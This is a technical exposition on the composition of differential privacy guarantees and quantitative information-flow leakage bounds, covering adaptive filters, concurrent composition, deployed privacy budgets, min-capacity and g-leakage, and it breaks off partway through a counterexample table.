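Researchers model the analyst as an adversary in a game. The version that Murtagh and Vadhan use starts with a fixed list of parameters, (ε₁, δ₁), …, (εₖ, δₖ), and a hidden bit b, which is 0 or 1 and stays the same throughout. In round i:

1. The adversary looks at all the earlier answers. It then chooses an algorithm Mᵢ that satisfies (εᵢ, δᵢ)-differential privacy and two neighbouring datasets, one labelled 0 and the other labelled 1.
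2. The system runs Mᵢ, with fresh randomness, on the dataset whose label is b.
3. The adversary sees the output.

The adversary's view consists of all k outputs and its own coin tosses. The list of parameters guarantees (ε_g, δ_g)-differential privacy under adaptive composition if, for every adversary, its views under b = 0 and b = 1 satisfy the differential privacy inequality with ε_g and δ_g.

The adversary chooses the datasets, so it knows their full contents but not which of the two the system used. This covers the worst case for a real person. Suppose that in each round the dataset labelled 1 contains Alice's true record and the one labelled 0 contains a dummy record. The datasets can change from round to round, perhaps from a hospital's to an employer's, and the guarantee still limits what all the answers together reveal about her.

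### Why adaptive questions usually cost nothing extra

Murtagh and Vadhan prove that the best possible bound for a given list of parameters is the same in this game as when the adversary chooses every algorithm at the start. An adaptive adversary can always ignore the answers, so it does at least as well as a non-adaptive one. To show that it does no better, they use the fact that a report from randomised response is enough to reproduce the output of any algorithm with the same parameters. This makes it possible to simulate the whole game:

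1. Run randomised response on b once for each pair of parameters, and store the k reports.
2. Find out which algorithm and datasets the adversary picks first. Convert the first report into an output of that algorithm, and show it to the adversary.
3. Find out what the adversary picks next, convert the second report, and continue to the end.

The adversary's choices affect only how the simulator converts each report. The reports depend on b and the fixed parameters, and the simulator makes no further use of b. The adversary's view is therefore a processed version of k ordinary runs of randomised response, so it cannot reveal more about b than those runs do.

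The proof works only if each round uses fresh randomness. Suppose the first algorithm is randomised response and the second publishes whether the first flipped its answer. The second output on its own is independent of the secret, but the two outputs together reveal the secret completely.

### The exception for the exponential mechanism

The argument above assumes that each pair of parameters has a single worst-case algorithm. This assumption can fail if the designer uses further knowledge about the algorithms to seek a tighter bound. Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2020), in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, found a case in which adaptive choices increase the privacy loss even though every ε is fixed in advance.

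The exponential mechanism picks one option from a list, favouring options with high scores. It might report the most common job title in some group of users, for example. The probability of choosing option y is proportional to

exp( ε · u(x, y) / 2Δ ),

where u(x, y) is the score of y on dataset x, and Δ is the most that one person can change any score.

For the exponential mechanism and a given pair of neighbouring datasets, the privacy loss lies between t − ε and t for some t between 0 and ε. This range is half as wide as the range from −ε to ε that ε-differential privacy allows in general. The adversary can influence t by choosing the scores and datasets.

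The worst case for a given t is an uneven form of randomised response with only two possible losses, t and t − ε. If ε = 1 and t = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 with probability 94% and −0.9 otherwise. If t = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 with probability 15% and −0.1 otherwise. The adversary therefore chooses between a likely small increase in the total loss and an unlikely large one. Dong and colleagues describe the total loss as a random walk that the adversary wants to push past ε_g. The adversary may need to gamble on large steps after several steps down, while small, likely steps may be better after several steps up.

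For example, suppose there are two rounds with ε = 1, and b is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An adversary that must fix both values of t in advance can guess b correctly at most 64.4% of the time. An adaptive adversary can guess correctly 65.2% of the time by starting with t = 0.5, then using t = 0.25 if the first loss was positive and t = 0.75 if it was negative. For two arbitrary algorithms with ε = 1, the limit is 73.1% with or without adaptivity.

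For k ≥ 4 rounds with the same ε, Dong and colleagues prove that the gap exists whenever ε_g is between 0 and (k − 3)ε, and that it disappears once ε_g is at least (k − 1)ε. They believe the gap is small, and their numerical checks support this for moderate k, but they have not proved it. The gap may be larger when the values of ε differ.

The special analysis is still useful. In numerical comparisons, the bound for queries fixed in advance allows about four times as many queries as the optimal bound for general algorithms. A dashboard with a set list of statistics can use that bound. A live query service needs the adaptive bound, which still allows about three times as many queries in some settings.

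### When the analyst chooses the parameters too

Suppose an analyst queries one count after another, adding Laplace noise with the same ε each time, and stops when a noisy count exceeds some threshold. The analyst could make any number of queries, so no total ε can be fixed in advance. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) introduced two tools for this situation.

A privacy filter enforces a cap (ε_g, δ_g). Before each query, it takes the parameters of all previous queries and the proposed one, and returns "continue" or "halt". It is valid if, for every adversary, the probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε_g while the filter still returns "continue" is at most δ_g.

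After each query, a privacy odometer reports an upper bound on the privacy loss so far, but it does not cap that loss. With probability at least 1 − δ_g, these bounds must hold in every round.

Simple addition works for both. When δ = 0, each query adds at most its own ε to the loss, however the analyst chose that ε, so the total loss in any run is at most the sum of the chosen values. Rogers and colleagues extend this to positive δ by also adding up the δ values and halting when their sum exceeds an allowance.

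An analyst cannot take the same shortcut with advanced composition and put the realised parameters into the formula, because the formula bounds the loss after a number of queries fixed beforehand. An adversary that can choose when to stop will stop when the loss happens to be high. If a bound has a 5% chance of failing at each of ten roughly independent checks, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least once.

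Rogers and colleagues prove that, for a dataset of n people, the fluctuation term in an odometer's bound must grow in proportion to √(Σεᵢ² · log(log(n)/δ_g)). Advanced composition has log(1/δ_g) in place of log(log(n)/δ_g). The difference is modest, and it disappears when δ_g is much smaller than 1/n, as is usual in practice.

A filter can avoid the extra factor because it only needs to control the loss up to one preset cap. The 2016 filter has the same growth rate as advanced composition but larger constants. *DDUO* (2021), which describes a tool for checking differential privacy as a program runs, still reported slightly worse constants when parameters are chosen adaptively.

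Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed that price. If every query has δ = 0, their filter allows another query as long as

½ Σ εᵢ² ≤ ρ,

with the proposed query included in the sum. The whole interaction then satisfies (ε_g, δ_g)-differential privacy, with ε_g given by the conversion from ρ in the previous section. For 100 queries with ε = 0.1 and δ_g = 10⁻⁶, the 2016 filter needs a cap of about 8.7. The newer one needs about 5.8, which is the same as Steinke's version of advanced composition for parameters fixed in advance.

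The proof converts each query's guarantee into zero-concentrated differential privacy with parameter ½εᵢ². It then tracks a quantity that grows exponentially with the privacy loss and shrinks as the sum of these parameters grows. This quantity is a supermartingale, meaning its expected value after the next query is never more than its current value, however the adversary chooses that query. No stopping rule can raise its expected value above the starting value, so the bound holds no matter when the interaction ends.

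### A sequence of charges

Suppose a curator sets a cap of ε_g = 3. The first rule limits the sum of the ε values to 3. The second, the filter of Whitehouse and colleagues with δ_g = 10⁻⁶, limits the sum of their squares to about 0.2945. The analyst starts with a small ε, finds the answers too noisy, and raises it.

| Request | Running sum of ε (limit 3) | Running sum of ε² (limit 0.2945) |
|---|---|---|
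| 40 queries with ε = 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| 10 queries with ε = 0.1 | 3.0, budget spent | 0.20 |
| 9 more with ε = 0.1 | Halted | 0.29 |
| 1 more with ε = 0.1 | Halted | Would be 0.30, so halted |

The first rule allows 50 queries and the second allows 59. Under both rules, the filter checks each query's charge before the system runs it, so the query that would exceed the budget never runs.

The first rule is much better when a few queries each have a large ε. Each run of randomised response has an ε of about 1.099. The first rule allows two runs, for a total of 2.197, and halts before the third. The second rule allows none, because 1.099² is about 1.207, which already exceeds its limit. A curator should therefore choose the rule before the first query, based on the queries analysts are likely to make.

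An odometer for the same interaction would give a running bound on the privacy loss instead of halting. Whitehouse and colleagues give three kinds. One, tuned in advance, gives about 6.2 after 100 queries with ε = 0.1 each, compared with 5.8 for a bound that is valid only at that point. No odometer is the tightest at every point, because a bound that is tight early must be looser later. Each query must also satisfy a slightly stronger property than (ε, δ)-differential privacy, because these odometers bound the privacy loss itself.

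### Exact accounting under full adaptivity

The filter above keeps one number for each query, which is less precise than tracking the full privacy loss distribution. A natural alternative would combine the distributions for all queries so far and stop when the result exceeds a preset curve. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) examines whether such filters are valid, and describes Rényi-based accounting as the current state of the art for fully adaptive use.

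*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the natural filter is not valid in general. Apart from unusual queries that nobody uses in practice, it exactly meets every possible budget only if all combinations of the permitted queries have a strict order from more private to less private. Gaussian queries have such an order, given by the parameter μ, and the filter works for them.

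Two ways of using randomised response cannot always be ranked by privacy. With an even prior, an adversary guesses the secret correctly 73.1% of the time after one run with ε = 1 and 68.0% of the time after four runs with ε = 0.5, so the four runs are more private by that measure. But they can produce a privacy loss of 2, while the single run's loss never exceeds 1. An adversary that has seen an earlier answer can pick whichever option suits its position, much as it can with the exponential mechanism. Each option may fit the remaining budget even though the strategy of switching between them exceeds it.

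For the common filter with an (ε, δ) budget, Regehr and colleagues prove that the interaction still satisfies (χε, χδ)-differential privacy, where χ grows only as a power of the logarithms of 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of rounds. Although this growth is slow, a curator who has promised a specific ε cannot ignore the factor. The simpler filters for pure, Rényi and Gaussian differential privacy are safer because they are valid without this extra factor.

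### Separate accounts for people and parts of the data

A standard privacy budget records the same loss for everyone after each query, based on the person whose data could change the answer most. Feldman and Zrnic's 2021 work on Rényi filters made it possible to track each person's loss separately. Each person's recorded loss then depends on how much their own data can change the answers, and the system leaves their data out of later queries once that loss reaches the cap.

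In the earlier example, each Gaussian release adds ρ = 1/200 for a person who can change the answer by 1, so that person reaches a cap of ρ = 0.5 after 100 releases. For a person whose data changes each answer by only 0.2, each release adds 0.2²/200, or 0.0002, so they could take part in 2,500 releases under the same cap. In model training, many people's gradients may be well below the clipping limit, so those people could take part in many more training steps.

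This method depends on fully adaptive composition. In training, a person's privacy loss at each step depends on her gradient, which depends on the model produced by earlier noisy steps, so nobody can know the privacy losses in advance. The curator must also keep each person's running total secret, because it depends on her data. As people with unusual data reach their caps and are dropped, the remaining dataset may become less representative.

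A curator can also use less of the privacy budget by dividing the data. If one query uses only records from Ohio and another only records from Texas, a single record can affect only one answer. Together, the queries then use the larger of their two values of ε instead of the sum, a result known as parallel composition. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* (Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues, 2023) extends this to queries that use overlapping parts of the data, where the budget used can fall between the maximum and the sum.

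The saving holds if neighbouring datasets are defined as differing by the addition or removal of one record, but Guerra-Balboa and colleagues show that it can fail if they are defined as differing by a change to one record. Under the second definition, neighbouring datasets always have the same size, so an algorithm can publish the exact size with ε = 0. If a hospital applies this algorithm separately to patients with and without a disease, changing one patient's diagnosis always changes both counts, so the combined release is not differentially private for any ε.

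### Queries to several systems at once

So far, each query has produced one answer and ended. Some private algorithms are interactive and keep a hidden state while they answer a series of questions. An adversary with access to two such systems can ask the first a question, use the answer to choose a question for the second, and then go back to the first. This can happen when several organisations run query services on data about the same people. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan and Wang, 2021) began the study of this situation.

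There was reason to worry, because standard zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography, which convince someone of a fact without revealing anything else, can leak other information when several run at the same time. The simulation for the ordinary adaptive game also doesn't directly apply, since it converts each stored report into a single complete output, whereas an interactive system has to answer each question before receiving the next.

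Vadhan and Wang solved this for systems with δ = 0. They show that a single simulator can use one report from randomised response to imitate such a system through an entire conversation with any adversary. Several interleaved conversations therefore reveal no more than several runs of randomised response, and the advanced and optimal composition bounds apply unchanged.

Their bound for positive δ was weaker. For k systems with the same parameters, the values of ε add up as usual, but the total δ is

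δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

instead of kδ. For ten systems with ε = 0.1, this is about 16 times δ rather than 10 times. With ε = 1, it is about 12,800 times.

Later work removed this penalty. Regehr and colleagues report that Lyu (2022) and Vadhan and Zhang (2023) showed that concurrent composition adds no privacy loss beyond ordinary composition for all the common forms of differential privacy, including those with positive δ and Rényi differential privacy. They also cite Hance and colleagues' proof that concurrent composition with adaptive parameters reduces to ordinary composition with adaptive parameters. Any remaining penalty therefore comes from the choice of parameters rather than from interleaving.

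These theorems bound the total loss across all the systems but don't enforce a cap. If five organisations each allow ε = 1 on data about the same person, the combined guarantee is ε = 5 unless they share a filter.

### Budgets in deployed systems

Whoever runs the system chooses the size of the cap, which the mathematics does not determine. In 2021, a committee of senior Census Bureau officials set ε = 17.14 for the 2020 US Census redistricting tables about people and ε = 2.47 for those about housing units, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Each guarantee applies to a single record, for one person or one housing unit. The Bureau divided the budget among a planned set of tables, so it could not run out partway through a series of live queries. The Bureau later allocated more budget to other products from the same census, which adds to the total. The guarantees do not cover the figures that the Bureau published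 exactly, including state populations.

An ε of 17.14 allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 28 million, but the full curve shows more protection than this figure suggests. The Bureau's accounting used zero-concentrated differential privacy, with ρ = 2.56 for the tables about people. If the noise is treated as Gaussian, an adversary who accepts a false positive rate of 5% must still have a false negative rate of at least 27%. That protection is meaningful, though much weaker than in the earlier example with ρ = 0.5, where the minimum false negative rate was 74%.

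The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's final *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) do not set one acceptable ε for every use. They treat the unit of privacy as part of the guarantee, since the same ε gives a much weaker guarantee when it covers a single event than when it covers everything a person has contributed.

Advertising measurement in web browsers shows why it matters which unit a privacy budget applies to. Google's Attribution Reporting API let advertisers count purchases that followed an ad without tracking individual users. Google limited the total amount that each ad view or click could contribute to the encrypted reports, and advertising companies chose the ε for the aggregated results, up to a maximum of 64. Once a click reached its limit, the browser sent no more contributions from it, but the next click had its own limit. Google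 announced in October 2025 that it would retire the system.

*Cookie Monster* (2024), by Tholoniat and colleagues, proposes a stricter design. Each device keeps a filter for each advertiser and each period, such as a week. When the budget for a period runs out, the device still sends an encrypted report but leaves out that period's data, so the advertiser cannot learn anything from a refusal.

Even this budget resets each period, and critics object that the resets leave lifetime privacy loss unlimited. Tang, Korolova and colleagues made this objection in 2017 about Apple's collection of usage data from Mac computers. They found that the software allowed a privacy loss of up to 16 each day, so the possible total was 16 times the number of days since the user had opted in. Under advanced composition, the bound grows more slowly but still without limit. With a weekly budget of ε = 0.1 and δ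 = 10⁻⁶, it is about 14.6 after ten years, compared with 52 from the plain sum.

The main argument for resetting a privacy budget is that a permanent cap would eventually end all data collection, including collection that people find useful. Resets are also easier to defend when each period's data is new. A weekly budget limits what an advertiser can learn from one week's browsing, and this week's purchases may have little to do with last year's. Summing privacy loss over a person's lifetime also assumes that someone can link all the reports to that person, which a system can make harder by discarding identifiers.

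This reply is reasonable for short-lived facts but weak for lasting ones. A chronic illness or a home address can influence a person's data every week, so each new budget allows the release of more evidence about the same fact. Discarding identifiers helps only if the operator does it and nobody can reconstruct the links, and differential privacy guarantees neither. An operator that resets its budget should therefore describe its guarantee as protection for one period's activity and also publish the total budget over several years.

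## Min-entropy leakage of combined channels

Values of ε can be added up in a differential privacy budget because they do not depend on the adversary's prior beliefs. However, min-entropy leakage varies with the prior, and two releases can together leak more than the sum of their separate leakages. A running total therefore requires a bound that holds for every prior, and min-capacity provides one.

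### Min-capacity from the channel table

After seeing the output of channel C, the adversary guesses the secret correctly with probability

V(π, C) = Σᵧ maxₓ π(x) · C(x, y).

No π(x) is larger than V(π), the probability that the best guess is right before any observation. Replacing every π(x) with V(π) therefore cannot make the sum smaller:

V(π, C) ≤ V(π) · Σᵧ maxₓ C(x, y).

Dividing by V(π) and taking logarithms gives an upper bound on the leakage that no longer contains the prior. If all secrets are equally likely, every π(x) equals V(π) and the bound is exact. The largest leakage over all priors is therefore

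min-capacity = log₂ Σᵧ maxₓ C(x, y).

To calculate it, take the largest entry in each column of the table, add them up, and take the logarithm of the sum. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) attributes this formula to earlier work.

For randomised response, the largest entry in each column is 3/4. These entries sum to 1.5, so the min-capacity is log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits, the same as the leakage with an even prior. For the door lock, each of the two columns contains a 1, so the min-capacity is 1 bit.

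### Two channels with distinct or shared inputs

Suppose two respondents each answer once about themselves. The combined table has a row for each pair of secrets and a column for each pair of reports. If the outcome of one channel does not influence the other once the secrets are fixed, each entry is a product, C₁(x₁, y₁) · C₂(x₂, y₂). The two secrets can vary separately, so the largest entry in a column is the product of the two separate maxima. Adding over all columns gives

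Σ max C₁(x₁, y₁) · C₂(x₂, y₂) = ( Σ max C₁(x₁, y₁) ) · ( Σ max C₂(x₂, y₂) ).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the min-capacities add exactly. For the two respondents, the total is 1.17 bits. If all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the adversary's chance of guessing both answers correctly rises from 1/4 to 9/16, a factor of 1.5².

The proof requires the channels to be independent given their inputs, but the secrets can be correlated. Min-capacity is a maximum over all priors, including correlated ones, so the sum is still an upper bound when the respondents are, for example, a married couple whose answers are correlated.

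For a shared input, each entry of the combined table is C₁(x, y₁) · C₂(x, y₂), with the same x in both factors. The proof again requires independence given the secret, for example because the respondent tosses fresh coins each time. One value of x now has to serve both factors, so

maxₓ C₁(x, y₁) · C₂(x, y₂) ≤ maxₓ C₁(x, y₁) · maxₓ C₂(x, y₂).

The min-capacity of the combination is therefore at most the sum of the component channels' min-capacities. Kawamoto and colleagues credit this result to Espinoza and Smith's *Min-entropy as a resource* (2013).

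The bound can be loose. If one respondent answers twice, the four columns have maxima of 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 9/16. These add up to 1.5, so two runs have the same min-capacity as one run, 0.585 bits, while the sum is 1.17. With an even prior, the second report is no help to an adversary with a single guess. If it agrees with the first, the best guess stays the same, and if it disagrees, the adversary is back to even odds. (Further runs do raise the leakage, as the next section explains.)

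If the two channels share random coin tosses, the entries of the combined table are no longer products of the individual channels' entries, and the total leakage can exceed the sum of the two channels' leakages.

### Why leakage under a fixed prior does not add up

Even when the adversary's prior is known, summing the channels' actual leakages under that prior, instead of their min-capacities, does not give a valid bound on the combined leakage. This is true even if the channels are independent.

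Suppose the adversary believes the respondent's secret is "yes" with probability 0.8. As with the 90% prior in the first section, "yes" remains the best guess after one run of randomised response, even if the report is "no" (0.8 · 1/4 = 0.2 for "yes", against 0.2 · 3/4 = 0.15 for "no"). The run therefore leaks 0 bits.

With two runs, the best guess changes to "no" if both reports are "no". The probability that the secret is "yes" and both reports are "no" is 0.8 · 1/16 = 0.05, while the probability that the secret and both reports are "no" is 0.2 · 9/16 = 0.1125. For the other three pairs of reports, the best guess is still "yes", and they contribute 0.45, 0.15 and 0.15. Vulnerability rises from 0.8 to 0.8625, so the leakage is log₂(0.8625/0.8), or about 0.11 bits, whereas the separate leakages sum to zero.

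One report of "no" lowers the probability of "yes" from 80% to 57%, and a second lowers it to 31%, so the best guess changes only after the second report. Under the original prior, each run on its own has zero min-entropy leakage, so a curator who added up these values would get a total of zero for any number of runs and never use up the leakage budget.

A running total must therefore count each release at its min-capacity. The curator would then add 0.585 bits for each run, and the total would be valid for any adversary. It would also be very cautious here, because an adversary who is already right 80% of the time can gain at most log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits, in total, which is less than the curator would add for one run.

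### Adaptive queries

Column maxima also give a bound when the second query depends on the first answer. Smith (2012) presented bounds for adaptive composition, cascades and repeated runs in the talk *Some Recent Results on Min-Entropy Leakage*. A bound on min-capacity takes a few lines to derive.

Let D be the channel that the analyst uses after seeing the answer y₁. The probability of the pair (y₁, y₂) is C₁(x, y₁) · D(x, y₂). For a fixed y₁, the column maxima over all y₂ add up to at most maxₓ C₁(x, y₁) times the sum of the column maxima of D. Adding over y₁ gives

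total min-capacity ≤ min-capacity of C₁ + largest min-capacity of any D the analyst might choose.

Here D must describe the second answer given both the secret and y₁. If the second query uses fresh randomness, D is the ordinary table for that query.

The same argument works when the analyst decides how much leakage to allow for each query. Suppose a curator sets a cap of B bits and rejects any query whose min-capacity would take the running total above B. After a first query with min-capacity c, the remaining queries can have a combined min-capacity of at most B − c, whatever the first answer was. Working backwards from the last query shows that the whole interaction has a min-capacity of at most B. The running total is therefore a valid filter, much like the sum of the ε values under pure differential privacy.

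Each test of a secret number in the first section has a min-capacity of 1 bit, so adding the capacities of ten tests gives a leakage bound of 10 bits. This bound is exact for the ten comparisons but far too high for the ten equality tests. The curator could get a lower bound for the equality tests only by analysing them together.

### Cascades

Espinoza and Smith (2012), in *Min-entropy leakage of channels in cascade*, prove that a cascade leaks at most as much as its first channel, for every prior. They also show that the second channel's leakage gives no comparable bound.

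For example, suppose one of ten employees reported a safety violation, and the adversary considers each equally likely. The first program outputs whether it was Alice, and the second applies randomised response to that answer. The second program leaks 0 bits about its own input, because "not Alice" has a prior probability of 90% and remains the best guess whether the output is "yes" or "no". But the adversary can guess Alice after a "yes" and someone else after a "no", which raises the chance of naming the right employee from 10% to 15%. The cascade therefore leaks 0.585 bits about who reported the violation.

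Min-capacity does not have this problem, because Espinoza and Smith prove that the min-capacity of a cascade is at most that of either channel. The second channel limits it because each entry of the combined table is a weighted average of entries in one column of the second table, and an average cannot exceed the largest of those entries. In the example, the second program has a min-capacity of 0.585 bits, so the cascade reaches the limit.

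This result also covers data that a system never reads. Differential privacy researchers often use an example from Cynthia Dwork, in which someone knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. Publishing that average then reveals his height. The relationship between his height and the published data acts as the first channel, and the publication is the second. Alvim and colleagues prove that the min-capacity of the publication bounds the leakage about his height, whatever correlations the adversary knows. An exact average has many possible values, so publishing it has a large min-capacity and the bound permits this leak.

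*An Operational Approach* (2018) defines a measure, maximal leakage, that accounts for this concern. It uses the largest factor by which seeing the output improves an adversary's chance of guessing the value of any function of the secret, including randomised functions. For a finite table in which every secret has positive probability, the logarithm of this factor equals the min-capacity. A curator therefore doesn't need to know which fact about the secret the adversary wants.

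Cascades can also be used to compare channels. Espinoza Becerra (2014), in *Foundations of quantitative information flow*, shows that channel B never leaks more than channel A, for any prior and any way of scoring guesses, only if B is a cascade that starts with A. For instance, a survey that reports the truth with probability 0.7 is equivalent to randomised response followed by a clerk who preserves the report with probability 0.9. Kawamoto and colleagues prove that such comparisons still hold when the channels are composed with others, whether the inputs are distinct or shared. An analyst can therefore replace a complicated component with a simpler one that leaks at least as much and still obtain a valid upper bound on the whole system's leakage.

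### Partial and approximate guesses

So far, the adversary has gained only by guessing the whole secret in one attempt. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced g-leakage for other goals, such as guessing part of a secret, coming close to it, or succeeding within several tries. A gain function g(w, x) gives the adversary's score for making guess w when the secret is x. The best expected scores before and after the observation are

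V_g(π) = max_w Σₓ π(x) · g(w, x)

V_g(π, C) = Σᵧ max_w Σₓ π(x) · C(x, y) · g(w, x).

The g-leakage is log₂( V_g(π, C) / V_g(π) ). For an adversary with two tries, w is a pair of secrets, and the score is 1 if the pair contains the correct secret and 0 otherwise.

Alvim and colleagues call their main theorem about this measure the Miracle Theorem. It states that min-capacity is an upper bound on g-leakage, for every prior and every non-negative gain function. The proof resembles the derivation of min-capacity. In the formula for V_g(π, C), replace each C(x, y) with the largest entry in its column. No gain is negative, so the replacement cannot lower the score. The column maxima then come out as a common factor:

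V_g(π, C) ≤ V_g(π) · Σᵧ maxₓ C(x, y).

A single capacity budget therefore covers adversaries with very different goals.

The theorem can fail when wrong guesses have negative scores. With an even prior, suppose an adversary gains 1 for guessing the respondent's secret correctly and loses 0.9 for guessing wrongly. The expected score rises from 0.05 before the report to 0.525 after it, a factor of 10.5, or about 3.4 bits, compared with a min-capacity of 0.585 bits. Adding 0.9 to every score makes the scores non-negative and brings the factor back to 1.5, but the ratio then no longer describes the adversary's net gain. For an attacker who loses points for mistakes, the difference between the two expected scores is a more useful measure, and it stays the same when every score shifts by a constant.

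The difference can also matter when all the scores are non-negative. The 2014 paper describes a database of 1,000 random 10-bit passwords and a program that reveals one random user's password. If the adversary wants the whole database, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. If any one password will do, it rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1. Both chances grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 10 bits, which is also the program's min-capacity. A budget in bits limits the factor by which the adversary's prospects improve, so a curator also needs to know how good those prospects were initially.

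The additive version is harder to calculate than min-capacity, which requires only the column maxima. Alvim and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether the largest possible rise in the probability of a correct guess, over all priors, reaches a given threshold, so no efficient method is known for large tables.

Gain functions provide a second reason not to rely on zero leakage under a skewed prior. Alvim and colleagues consider a cancer test that is positive for 90% of people with cancer and 7% of people without it. If 1 person in 125 has cancer, the best guess is "no cancer" whatever the result, so the test leaks 0 bits. But an insurer may gain much more from identifying a person with cancer than from confirming that someone is healthy. If the gain from each correct guess is inversely proportional to the prior probability of the condition, the leakage is log₂ 1.83, or about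 0.87 bits, which equals the min-capacity. Alvim and colleagues show that a gain function with leakage equal to the min-capacity exists for every prior that gives all secrets positive probability. With the 0.8/0.2 prior for randomised response, one run leaks the full 0.585 bits to an adversary who values a correct "no" four times as highly as a correct "yes".

### Corrections for a known prior

Min-capacity can be far too high if the prior is known and the adversary only wants to guess the whole secret. Kawamoto and colleagues give bounds that start from the actual leakages and add a correction. For a shared input and independent channels, min-entropy leakage satisfies

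total leakage ≤ leakage of C₁ + leakage of C₂ + log₂( largest π(x) / smallest positive π(x) ).

The correction is zero for a uniform prior and grows as the prior becomes more skewed. The bound for n channels includes this correction n − 1 times. The table shows both kinds of bound for two runs of randomised response.

| Two runs, one respondent | Even prior | Prior 0.8/0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact leakage | 0.585 bits | 0.109 bits |
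| Sum of separate leakages | 1.170 bits | 0 bits (not a valid bound) |
| Sum with correction | 1.170 bits | 2 bits |
| Sum of min-capacities | 1.170 bits | 1.170 bits |

In this example, the correction makes the bound worse than the sum of min-capacities. It can help when most of the probability is spread almost evenly and a few secrets are very unlikely. Kawamoto and colleagues remove those secrets from the prior, apply the bound to the rest, and add a term for the resulting error. If the removed secrets have total probability r, and V is the chance of a correct guess from the remaining secrets, the error is at most log₂(1 + r/V).

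They test this on a channel with three secrets, with probabilities 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50. The two likely secrets produce similar outputs, while the unlikely one is easier to recognise. Ten independent runs leak 0.1319 bits, but the sum of min-capacities gives a bound of 4.114 bits. Removing the unlikely secret gives a bound of 0.7444 bits, of which about 0.454 bits come from the leakages of the remaining channel, about 0.262 from the nine corrections, and about 0.028 from the error term. This bound is still over five times the exact value, but much tighter than the capacity sum.

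The quality of the bound depends on which secrets are removed. In experiments with random 10 × 10 tables and six runs, removing too much probability produced bounds above 3.322 bits, the maximum possible leakage for ten equally likely secrets. The method also loses the main advantage of min-capacity, because the result applies only to adversaries with the assumed prior.

Channels with distinct inputs also need a correction if their secrets are correlated. For each pair of secrets, Kawamoto and colleagues divide the probability the pair would have if the secrets were independent by its actual probability. They then divide the largest of these ratios by the smallest, and the correction is the logarithm of the quotient. The bound requires that any two secrets that are each possible can also occur together. If the secrets are independent, the correction is zero and the leakages add exactly.

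Suppose two spouses each have a secret that is "yes" with probability 1/2, and their secrets match with probability 0.8. When each answers once, the correction of 2 bits gives an upper bound of 3.17 bits. The exact leakage is 0.585 bits, so the sum of the min-capacities, 1.17 bits, is again the tighter bound.

### The test on Crowds

Kawamoto and colleagues also tried their method on the Crowds anonymity protocol. The sender gives the message to a random user. Each user who receives it passes it to another random user with probability 0.7 and otherwise sends it to the server. An attacker who controls one user and the server can see who passed the message to either of them, but that person may be the original sender or may only have forwarded it.

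The test used Crowds on a network of mobile devices. As people move, routes break and the sender has to run the protocol again, which gives the attacker more evidence about the same secret. The network had 25 users, one of them corrupt, and each pair could communicate directly with probability 0.4. The attacker knew who could communicate with whom and had two guesses at the sender. PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic systems, calculated the channel table for each network layout.

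The combined table was already too large to be practical at five runs, but Kawamoto and colleagues obtained bounds for up to nine runs. They considered layouts that changed every two runs, every three runs or never. In separate timing tests on random channels, the time for an exact calculation grew rapidly with the number of components, while the time for the bound grew linearly.

If the 24 honest users are equally likely to be the sender, an attacker with two guesses succeeds with probability 1/12 before observing anything, so at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, can leak. The general correction for g-leakage would add 1 bit for each run after the first, even with a uniform prior, and would alone exceed this maximum by the fifth run. Kawamoto and colleagues instead used their min-entropy results, which need no correction for a uniform prior. The Miracle Theorem extends those bounds to an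 attacker with two guesses.

The experiment shows that the bounds are practical to compute when the exact leakage is not. It gives less evidence of how tight the bounds are over long series, because there are no exact values to compare them with.

### Leakage across a network

Calculating the leakage to every possible observer may be impractical in a large network. Ando and Guttman (2015), in *Composable Bounds on Information Flow from Distribution Differences*, look instead at a cut, a set of links that every route from the source of the secret to the observer must cross. They prove that the leakage to anyone beyond the cut is at most the leakage to someone who sees all the traffic on it. This holds because what happens beyond the cut depends on the secret only through the traffic that crosses it, so the source, the cut and the observer form a cascade.

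Ando and Guttman use David Chaum's dining cryptographers problem to illustrate leakage in a network. Three cryptographers, A, B and C, want to find out whether one of them paid for dinner without learning who. Each pair shares a secret coin toss. Each cryptographer announces whether her two tosses match, except that the payer announces the opposite. An odd number of announced differences means one of them paid.

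Suppose B or C paid. A already knows the coins she shares with each of them, so the announcements give her the result of the coin shared by B and C, reversed if B paid. If that coin is fair, she learns nothing about which of them paid. If it lands heads with probability 3/4, she receives one run of randomised response about the payer. With an even prior, this leaks 0.585 bits, even though both B and C remain possible. If A describes what she saw to the rest of her department, her colleagues can learn at most 0.585 bits about who paid. The bound fails if someone else at the table also talks to her colleagues, because A's messages are no longer a cut.

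Ando and Guttman use Christian Cachin's definition of conditional min-entropy, which takes the logarithm of the probability of a correct guess for each output and then averages over all outputs. Smith's later definition averages the probabilities first and then takes the logarithm. Taking the logarithm first can make the leakage negative. Suppose the adversary starts with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and an observation gives certainty half the time and even odds otherwise. Under Cachin's definition the leakage is about −0.085 bits, as if the observation had made the adversary less certain.

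This is a problem for the network theorem, whose proof requires the measure of leakage to be convex, meaning that merging two observations cannot increase the average leakage. Ando and Guttman's min-entropy measure is not convex, although they state that it is. As a counterexample, suppose the cut carries one of three messages, with the following probabilities.

| Secret | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 |
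|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| No | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

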